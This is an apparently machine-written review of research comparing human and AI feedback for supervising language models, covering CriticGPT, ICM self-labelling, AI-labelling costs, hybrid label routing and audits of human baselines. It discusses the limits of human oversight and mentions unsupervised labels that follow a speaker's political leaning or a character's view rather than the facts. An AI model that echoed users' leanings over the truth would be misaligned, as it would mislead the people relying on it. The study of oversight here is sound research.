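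How people work can matter even more. The specialists in *DeepFact* scored 30 points higher when they reviewed AI verdicts than when they checked claims alone, though part of that gain probably came from the AI. If a study reports only an unaided score, that score therefore reflects both the people's ability and the way they had to work.

### Bottleneck or team member

McAleese and colleagues conclude that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate AI output without help. They add that AI critics will keep improving and "Human intelligence will not," and use this to argue for giving people better assistance. The same reasoning can support a stronger view, that people will eventually have nothing left to add and their edits may start to remove correct comments. The CriticGPT results give this view some support, since people working with the model covered no more problems than the model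 did alone. But they also raised fewer false alarms than the model, and a better critic would have to remove that advantage before people became redundant.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, also call human supervision a key bottleneck, but they find a use for experts who can't solve the whole problem. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may still be able to rule out heart disease. In their method, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the one option in their own field is correct. From the cases where the specialist says no, researchers can estimate an AI model's accuracy:

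$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible answers and $q$ is the share of cases in which the AI avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. With four options and $q = 0.9$, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so at this accuracy the method needs about 3.9 times as many "no" answers as full answers for the same precision. It also needs a fixed list of options and specialists who are reliably right within their own fields. Many tasks that worry researchers, such as reviewing a long program, have no such list.

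Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure what people and AI achieve together, rather than mainly comparing one with the other. They would score a team on its results, on what the person learns and whether they trust the AI the right amount, and on how well the person and AI communicate and recover from mistakes. They cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate on its own reduced the team's performance, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. If that happens in supervision, choosing the critic that scores best on its own could make oversight worse.

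Part of their case is about jobs and inequality, and a reader could accept it without believing that teams are better supervisors. The claim about supervision can be tested by repeating a three-arm study with each new generation of models. If people are becoming redundant, the gap between the team and the AI alone should shrink to zero for both false alarms and missed faults. The people would need good working conditions each time, because rushing them could also close the gap.

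Recruiting people for every new model is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing AI alone for quick screening, using simulated people while developing a system, and recruiting real participants before deployment. They warn that simulated people probably show less fatigue and bias than real people do. This is a serious weakness for studying oversight, because fatigue is one of the main reasons that real reviewers miss faults.

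## One study with four human baselines

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues compared one AI method with four human baselines: crowd labels, five recruits, a small set of Anthropic's own production labels, and a larger set of them. The method beat the first three, but with a strong model it lost to the larger set of production labels.

### How a model labels its own data

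The method is called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". It then searches for the set of true-or-false labels, $D$, with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when given all the other labelled claims. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

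The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, assigns the label that is most likely according to the model, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape poor starting points.

The repair step is important because the penalty for contradictions is small. Take four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose the labels favour honesty and correct code, and the model gives each label a probability of 90%. The score is $50 \times 4 \times \ln 0.9$, or about −21. If all four claims are marked true, the model may pick up the pattern and give each label 95%. That scores about −10, minus 4 for the contradictions, so the nonsensical labels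 score higher, at about −14. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every comparison of chatbot answers the same label.

### Crowd labels with one annotation each

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on new items:

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels (ICM) |
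|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowd) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Only the Alpaca row compares the method with labels from people. The paper calls the 2.5-point lead substantial, but with 933 test items, each score has a sampling error of about ±3 points. The human baseline also had the disadvantage described earlier, since each training label came from one person and each test label from a vote of four.

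The crowd labels probably came from AlpacaFarm, for which Dubois and colleagues collected human preferences on 10,000 Alpaca instructions. By the earlier estimates, one crowd worker is right about 74% of the time and a majority vote of three is right about 83% of the time. If errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the four-person reference is also right about 83% of the time. The ICM model is then right about 77% of the time and the model trained on crowd labels about 73%, so ICM looks better than one worker and worse than a small panel.

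The Alpaca test may also be too easy to reveal differences in label quality. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the study. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label did less than one percentage point worse than showing it correctly labelled examples. If random labels can do that well, beating crowd labels on this test is weak evidence about human feedback.

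### Five people guessing an author's gender

For the blog task, Wen and colleagues hired five people on Upwork, all native speakers with extensive experience reading and writing. Their accuracy was 60% on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on 48 training pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

These scores seem to be averages of individual scores rather than majority-vote scores. A majority vote on 48 pairs could score 52.1% or 54.2% but nothing in between, whereas 129 correct out of 240 individual answers is 53.8%. If the 60% is also an average and the errors are independent, a majority vote of the five would have been right 68% of the time, still well below the model's 80%.

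Practice might have helped more. The recruits chose between two posts without practicing first, though the researchers could have shown them the training pairs with the right answers. A specialist in writing style would have been an even stronger baseline. The result supports the claim that the model is better than untrained readers, which is narrower than the paper's claim that it is "strongly superhuman" at this task.

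Wen and colleagues also used the recruits' labels as examples for the model, which worked much worse than ICM. These labels were wrong 46% of the time, so almost any other source of labels would have worked better. By the earlier formula for random errors, all 240 together contain only as much information as one to two correct labels.

The pretrained model may contribute more to the accuracy than ICM does. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model scored about 75% on this task without any examples, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. With correctly labelled examples it scored about 78%, so a labelling method could add only about three points. They think the gap between the 75% and 65% scores may come partly from the format of the prompts. The original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word.

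When the researchers ran the official ICM code on this task, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to 60%. On Alpaca it reached 75% and then fell to 46%. The original authors confirmed that the settings matched theirs. A simpler method, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, matched correct labels on the blog task when the researchers kept only confident or consistent predictions. The model therefore has the ability, but ICM may not be a reliable way to bring it out.

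### Anthropic's production labels

Production labels are a much harder baseline than crowd labels, because a company has paid for quality and uses them to train its products. The paper's result on this baseline changed between versions:

| | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reward models built from | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
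| Preference data | Nearly 400,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Judge of the assistants | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Result | AI side wins 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

In the first version, Wen and colleagues wrote that the AI-supervised model outperformed the human-supervised one. In the revision, it was ahead on chat and safety but behind on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the production labels are especially good for tasks with clear right answers. An average of these results depends on the mix of test prompts, and a company that mainly sells a coding assistant would not regard the two models as equal even if their averages matched.

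The revision changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell why the lead disappeared. Among other changes, it used a faster variant of ICM, which labels examples in batches and trains the model on them instead of putting them all in one prompt.

Even this human baseline was far weaker than what Anthropic could achieve. In the June version, the publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant, which the researchers attribute to Haiku's longer training on more data with a better reward model. The experiment compares two sources of labels within a modest training run, so it can't show that ICM could replace Anthropic's whole process.

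Another problem is that nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what the judge learned from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI among the training techniques, and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, but it does not describe the data behind the reward model that judged the two assistants. If that reward model learned mainly from the same pool of human labels, it probably favours the human-supervised assistant. If it learned largely from AI feedback given by related Claude models, it may favour the AI-supervised one, as in the experiments on preference leakage. It may have learned from both, so even the direction of any bias is uncertain. Asking people to judge a few hundred of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them would have been a useful check.

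### From 512 human labels to 5,000

An appendix to the revised paper reports results for different numbers of labels. The researchers tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Reward models trained on 512 pairs with ICM labels averaged 63% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 74% for Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs, they averaged 69% and 79%.

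Wen and colleagues report that reward models trained on 5,000 ICM labels did better than those trained on 512 human production labels. The lead was 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Claude 4 Sonnet, this implies that the human labels produced a score of about 73% if the 6% means percentage points, or 74.5% if it is relative. Both scores are almost the same as the 74% from 512 ICM labels, so the lead seems to come from having ten times as many labels. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives the human labels 54% or 60%, so ICM was ahead even with equal numbers of labels.

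The strongest human baseline in the study uses 5,000 production labels. ICM scored slightly higher than this baseline with Claude 3.5 Haiku but lower on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, hard chat questions and a mathematics test. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these parts, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

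With 5,000 labels, the stronger of the two models gained more from human feedback than the weaker one did. This is some evidence against Wen and colleagues' prediction that unsupervised methods will outperform human feedback once models are far better than people at the tasks in question. They may still be right, because two models are too few to establish a trend and neither was far beyond human ability on most of the benchmark.

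Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar effect with more data. When they increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points. The unsupervised methods they tested mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that a small training set mostly brings out what a model already knows, while a large one teaches it something new. They did not test ICM at this size, partly because it was so slow; labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end chips.

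### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. That poem always counted as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

This failure is expected, because the poems contain no information about what this reader likes. ICM finds a pattern the model can already recognize, and it cannot detect that a particular person wants something else. The reader could supply the missing information with one sentence or a few labels. An assistant needs a lot of this kind of information, such as how a company wants complaints handled or how much detail a user likes.

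Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to label everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On one main dataset, its labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models tested, and they matched or beat models trained on human labels. However, the study trained chat models on the human labels and plain pretrained models on the ICM labels, so the two sides differed in more than their labels. In the other main dataset, the original researchers had removed scenarios on which annotators disagreed, which left the widely shared judgements that a model could most easily pick up from ordinary text.

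Opinions that vary between countries fall between these extremes. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions. A model given the ICM labels as examples predicted the most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real surveys. Results were weak for some countries. For Nigeria, adding four human labels raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%.

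Those four labels worked because the researchers asked about the questions on which ICM was least certain. Four labels on random questions left Nigeria at 42%. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little text from some populations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Britain was also among the three weakest countries. They ran these tests with a single random seed, but the result still suggests that letting the model label the questions whose answers it can predict, and asking people about the rest, is better than dropping human feedback.

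That plan depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found cases where this is doubtful. They asked models whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the unsupervised methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

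These tests replaced ICM with the simpler method of reusing predictions, so ICM's own results could differ. But the failure they found is more dangerous than the one with the poems, because labels that follow the wrong idea can be confident and consistent with one another, and nobody would notice the error without some trusted human labels.

### Claims that hold against the strongest baseline

The claim that ICM matches training on correct labels holds for about 2,000 examples on the paper's tests. Shrivastava and colleagues showed that this result is fairly easy to achieve. Reusing predictions and removing contradictions, without ICM's search, closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

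The TruthfulQA result also benefited somewhat from leaked information about the correct labels. The rule against contradictions required responses to the same question to receive the same predicted label if they shared the same correct label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the responses include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so a model that is sure London is wrong automatically labels the other three correctly. Removing the rule made Wen and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so the leak probably explains a small part of the score.

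The claim to outperform human supervision holds only against single crowd annotations, untrained readers and small sets of production labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 production labels on each side, ICM produced a worse reward model and an assistant that performed equally well on average. That is still impressive for a method that used no preference labels, and it makes ICM a plausible substitute where good labels are scarce, provided the model has already learned what people want.

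Wen, Ankner and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, that the method "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a description of the task or a written set of principles. The paper adds that people must check whether the model has understood those principles as intended. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls such methods semi-supervised if you consider the full training process. The paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues starts from the worry that people can't supervise very capable models well, but in its experiments human labels helped most on the hard questions where nearly every other reward model was close to guessing.

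## Unequal budgets of labels, money, time and model strength

Budget matching means giving the human and AI sides equal resources in a stated unit, and the choice of unit can decide which side looks better. Researchers usually match the number of labels, but they could also match money, time per judgement, the strength of the model giving feedback, or the effort spent tuning each side. Wen and colleagues' 5,000 AI labels beat 512 human labels partly because there were about ten times as many, though the AI labels could still have cost less in total. Working time was unequal in the study with nine AI agents, which compared 800 agent-hours with seven days' work by two people.

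The summary experiment by Lee and colleagues was equal in the number of labels and very unequal in other ways:

| Unit | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | About 92,000 | The same pairs |
| Cost at the prices the researchers quote | About $62,000 | About $5,500 |
| Labeller | OpenAI's contractors | A model much larger than the one in training |
| Tuning of instructions | None for this study | Best of eleven prompts |

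### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, so one human label costs as much as about 11 AI labels. For the AI side, they used GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each prompt had 830 tokens and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. They labelled every pair twice, once in each order:

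$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 0.03 + 61 \times 0.06}{1{,}000} = 0.057 \text{ dollars}$$

The price of human labeling comes from a Google Cloud price list, with rates of $90 to $129 per 1,000 blocks of 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words.

Neither figure is what the experiment actually cost, because the labeller was PaLM 2 Large, not GPT-4, and the human labels already existed. The AI figure may also be too low, because the procedure called the model twice for each order of the two responses, once to write its reasoning and again to read everything and choose. With both calls billed at GPT-4's prices, an AI label would have cost 11 cents, and the ratio of human to AI cost would have been 6 to 1.

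The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the cost of setting up the AI labeller. Including the first two would make AI look even cheaper, but setup can cancel most of the saving on a small project. Lee and colleagues chose their prompts using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task, which would cost $2,000 to $2,700 at 67 cents each. Adding that cost to a project with 92,000 pairs lowers the ratio of human to AI cost from 11 to about 8. With only 5,000 pairs, AI labelling would cost $2,300 to $3,000 in total, compared with $3,350 for human labelling.

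AI labels have since become even cheaper relative to human ones. Lambert estimated in 2026 that an AI label costs less than one cent and a human label about $1 or more, which makes the human label at least 100 times as expensive. The saving is smaller when the AI labeller reasons at length. At the 2023 prices, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61 would have raised the cost of an AI label from 6 cents to 17.

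### What $6,000 buys

Suppose a team has about $6,000 and pays the prices in Lee and colleagues' estimate. It can buy 9,000 single human labels, three human labels each for 3,000 pairs, or about 100,000 AI labels. As in the earlier example, each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. If all errors are random and independent, the earlier formula gives the number of error-free labels that each purchase is worth:

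| Purchase | Accuracy of the final label | Worth with plenty of pairs | Worth with only 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per pair | 80% | 3,240 | 1,080 |
| Majority of three people | 89.6% | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| AI | 85% | 49,000 | 1,470 |

With plenty of pairs, the AI labels provide about 15 times as much information as the best set of human labels the same budget could buy. Collecting one human label per pair also provides more information than collecting three, which supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect mostly single labels. But if the team has only 3,000 useful pairs, three human labels per pair provide the most information. The AI would label all the pairs for $180, and spending the rest of the budget wouldn't add information without a better model or more pairs.

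The AI's lead also depends on its errors being random, since buying more labels doesn't correct a bias. Even when single labels are better for training, a panel may be worth its price for a test set, where each label needs to be right.

Supporters of AI feedback can reasonably object to matching the number of labels, because low cost is a large part of the case for AI feedback. A developer with a fixed sum can buy either 9,000 human labels or 100,000 AI ones, so giving both sides 9,000 labels takes away the AI's main advantage. Equal spending is therefore the fairer test of whether AI is a cheaper substitute for people, and Lee and colleagues' equal counts put AI at a disadvantage on that question. But equal spending is the wrong test of whether AI judges better than people, because it rewards a low price as well as good judgement.

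Even under equal spending, researchers have to show that the extra AI labels help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, much of it labelled by AI models. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their small starting dataset, but adding pairs helped once they had been filtered with AI judges and reward models that had learned from human labels. In another test, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

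### Time and tools for each judgement

Two human labels can differ as much in quality as a human label and an AI label. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different working conditions, then trained a reward model on each checked set. The starting model's average benchmark score was 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
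| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before anyone checked them, the three sets had given scores within 0.6 points of one another, so the difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the gain in the last row is too large to be. In a separate experiment, filtering by AI alone added 0.1 points. Comparing AI filtering with the most basic human checking would probably show a near tie, while comparing it with the full protocol would show people clearly ahead.

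The protocol must have cost more per pair, since annotators had to search for facts and have an AI model run code. They also had AI help, but the rules didn't allow them to let it decide. Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation, but it is closer to the human-AI team arm of a three-arm study than to people working alone.

Similar effort can also improve AI feedback. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for summaries, and agreement with human labels ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%. The prompt with the lowest agreement did worst even though it included eight worked examples.

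### A critic stronger than the teacher

A gain credited to AI feedback can come from using a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) separate three jobs a model can do: a teacher writes example answers for SFT, a critic chooses between answers, and an evaluator judges the finished model. In many open-source projects of the time, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4. Training on the feedback looked very effective, but it was also the first time the trained model learned anything from GPT-4.

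To separate the two effects, the researchers trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. For AI feedback, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest to collect preference labels for DPO. For plain imitation, they used all the prompts for SFT. They scored each model by its win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

When models first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, further training on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised their win rates by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But for every model tested, imitating the answers of the model that gave the feedback worked at least as well as imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, adding the feedback brought little or no improvement over imitation alone.

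Their explanation is that feedback can only select from the answers being compared. In a small simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more, because the pairs contained too few good answers. Feedback could still work better than copying if the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's.

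In this comparison, the researchers tried three learning rates for imitation and only one for DPO, which favours imitation. They also made choices that favoured feedback, such as using the same model and prompt as critic and evaluator. However, that evaluator may have favoured imitation even more, because Li and colleagues found that judges have a much stronger bias towards models that copied their answers than towards models trained on their preferences. Human evaluators would have avoided this problem.

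The study has no human-feedback arm, so it can't show whether AI feedback is better or worse than human feedback. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to RLHF, where earlier work has documented clear gains over SFT. They suggest that people often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write, especially when they have thousands to produce. Comparing answers is also less work for people than writing them, but it can cost more with an AI model, which has to read two answers. At the GPT-4 prices above, reading two 400-token answers costs 2.4 cents, the same as writing one, and the instructions for the comparison add to that.

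The result still matters for comparing AI feedback with human feedback. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the AI labels transferred some of PaLM 2 Large's ability to a much smaller model. Training the small model to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries would have shown whether feedback was a good use of the larger model. A stronger labeller can't fully explain the gains from AI feedback, though, because a labeller the same size as the trained model also produced a clear improvement over SFT.

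### Splitting one budget

A developer can split a budget between human and AI labels. *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues (2025) uses preference routing, which sends some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model. Pooling the two kinds of label may not improve results. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels, the resulting summariser had a 71% win rate over SFT, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

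Choosing which pairs people label seems to work better. At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. Where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's label or had only a weak preference, the label was more likely to be wrong, so people relabelled some of these pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out doubtful AI ones, and repeated the process. The last reward model relabelled the whole dataset for DPO. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the final models had these win rates over SFT:

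| Source of labels | Anthropic conversations (HH-RLHF) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The routed mixture beat even the all-human labels, but it also had an extra round of cleaning. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to this cleaning, which removed noisy labels. Cleaning the human labels in the same way, with a reward model trained on all of them, would have made a stronger human baseline.

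The human labels may also have been unusually consistent. The reward models trained on the routed data matched held-out human labels about 90% of the time, compared with 72–79% for Lee and colleagues' human-label reward models on data from the same two sources. A better reward model could explain part of the difference, but ordinary crowd labels are probably too noisy for any model to match 90% of them. With noisier annotators, 6–7% might not be enough.

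Label counts also don't reflect how difficult the chosen pairs are. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends spending limited budgets on pairs whose predicted scores are close. It acknowledges that some pairs are harder for people than others, but its experiments used a simulated oracle and gave every pair the same cost. If the chosen pairs take three times as long as average, 6–7% of the labels will take up about 20% of the annotators' time.

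Where people disagree, the developer also has to decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a small model predict each person's choices and three larger models estimate where it was wrong. Each possible question gets this score:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and $\mu$ is the larger models' average estimate. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.2, the score is 0.65. If $p$ is 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever $\mu$ is. The method therefore finds confident mistakes that a search for uncertain predictions would miss, as long as the larger models don't make the same mistakes. It then gives more weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, and to any group the developer wants to favour.

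Training only on true labels gave better predictions than training only on AI labels, and buying true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap. Choosing the questions by the small model's uncertainty closed 40–49%. Judging by the differences between methods, the whole gap was probably only one to three points on a 100-point scale. The all-AI baseline used labels from the small model, and labels from the three larger models might have made it stronger.

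The people in the training data were simulated. In a small final check, thirteen real raters ranked answers by how well they suited a described person. On average, they ranked the mixed-label and all-true-label models almost the same, but they put the all-true-label model first more often (38% of the time, against 27% for the mixed-label model).

Favouring one group can make overall results worse. Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen 10% of people, without giving extra weight to those the model predicted badly. This group received over a third of the questions, and its labels improved by nine to ten points, but the average for everyone and the results for the worst-served people fell.

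Developers can also choose between kinds of human judgement. In Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, two AI models guess the answer to each item, at no cost. The budget can buy either the true answer or a cheaper judgement of which guess is closer. If the buyer chooses items at random, the best plan includes some of the cheaper judgements whenever:

$$\rho > \frac{e_1-e_3}{e_2-e_3}$$

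A true answer costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison. Comparisons are worth buying when $\rho$ is greater than the information a true answer adds to the AI guesses divided by the information a comparison adds. If a true answer adds ten times as much information, for example, comparisons are worth buying once true answers cost more than ten times as much. But comparisons can't replace true answers entirely. As the share of true answers approaches zero, the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit, because a comparison shows which guess is closer, but not how wrong both are.

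Dong and colleagues tested the method on the politeness of 5,512 online requests, using it to estimate a statistical relationship rather than to train a model. For the same budget, it gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true answers. They calculated the comparisons from existing human scores, so the comparisons lacked the extra mistakes that real annotators would make. They also assumed that a true answer costs 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. But each true answer was the average of five people's ratings, so it would probably cost closer to five times as much, and the advantage could then be much smaller.

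## Audits of how human baselines are reported

Readers can check whether the human and AI sides had equal budgets only if a paper states how many people took part, how long they had and what they earned. Several research teams have audited large numbers of papers for such details. The audits found many gaps in reporting on the human side, and one found a similar problem on the AI side.

### A checklist for human baselines

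In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of large AI models, using a checklist they derived from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between people and AI, even though papers often claim "super-human" performance.

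*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites their work in support of these demands:

- Test enough people, ideally using a power calculation, which estimates how many it takes to detect a difference of a given size.
- Recruit people in a way that avoids a skewed sample, and state what level of expertise they represent.
- Give people and models the same test, and disclose any changes, such as a shorter version for people.
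- Report the statistical uncertainty of both scores.
- Give people suitable time, tools and incentives.

### The details most often missing

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, audited human evaluation of long AI-written texts, such as summaries, dialogue and stories. They started with 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three AI models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to study long texts and use human evaluation. Five readers then took a sample of 356, found that 284 really met both conditions, and checked those against 20 criteria. An AI model also labelled the wider set, but the main results come from the human readers:

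| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged, such as accuracy | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of people | 77% |
| Instructions | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Statistical uncertainty | 10% |
| Power calculation | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16, because some details don't always apply. For example, an agreement rate may be unnecessary if people settled their differences by discussion. The readers gave credit for any information about a detail, however little, so the percentages probably make reporting look better than it is.

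The median study used three human evaluators and 170 items, among papers that reported these numbers. With 170 independent comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about ±7.5 points, so a study of this size can easily miss a real difference. Half of the 284 papers also used AI judges. Researchers increasingly use human evaluation to check such judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in the papers that did this.

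Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered a wider range of human labelling, including labels for new datasets. They used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers again usually reported the number of items (86% of tasks), but less often reported the annotators' language proficiency (24%) or training (19%).

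Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that 90% of the papers in their audit reported recruitment, while Mei and colleagues found 35% in theirs. The figures probably differ because Mei and colleagues looked for the recruitment platform, such as Prolific, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues accepted a broader description of how researchers found people.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers describe human labelling in more detail when the labels are used to create a dataset than when they are used to evaluate a model. Evaluation studies more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. If comparisons of human and AI feedback follow this pattern, readers will know less about the people who judged the finished models than about those who supplied the training labels.

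### When a missing detail changes the result

*HumanVQA* audited 101 benchmark reports on images and text. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 28 don't state how many people took part, and only one gives the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* notes that a missing detail doesn't prove that a study was badly run or that its result is wrong. The researchers may have controlled these conditions carefully, but readers can't tell from the reports.

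To measure how much such conditions matter, *HumanVQA* tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or only after seeing the image. Their average accuracy ranged from 67% in the hardest condition to 81% in the easiest, and the gap reached 24 points on one benchmark. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people did in the hardest condition, but only 6 scored higher than people did in the easiest.

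Few human baselines would limit people to 80 milliseconds, so the full range exaggerates the problem in ordinary studies. But even with unlimited viewing time, people were five points more accurate when they were shown the question first, a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison.

People can do better than they did in even the easiest condition. On V\*, a benchmark that tests fine detail in large images, the published human score is 99%, while people in the new study scored at most 61%. The study used only some of the questions and offered fewer answer choices, which should have made guessing easier. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people could not zoom in, so some details were too small to see.

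### Outdated models on the AI side

A comparison can also be unfair to AI if it tests outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 papers, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the strongest one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it has been growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The figures here come from the September revision of the audit, which was first posted in May 2026.

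The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when testing took place. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose the models they test more carefully, or the assumed dates may be too late, which would make the models in undated tests look more outdated than they were.

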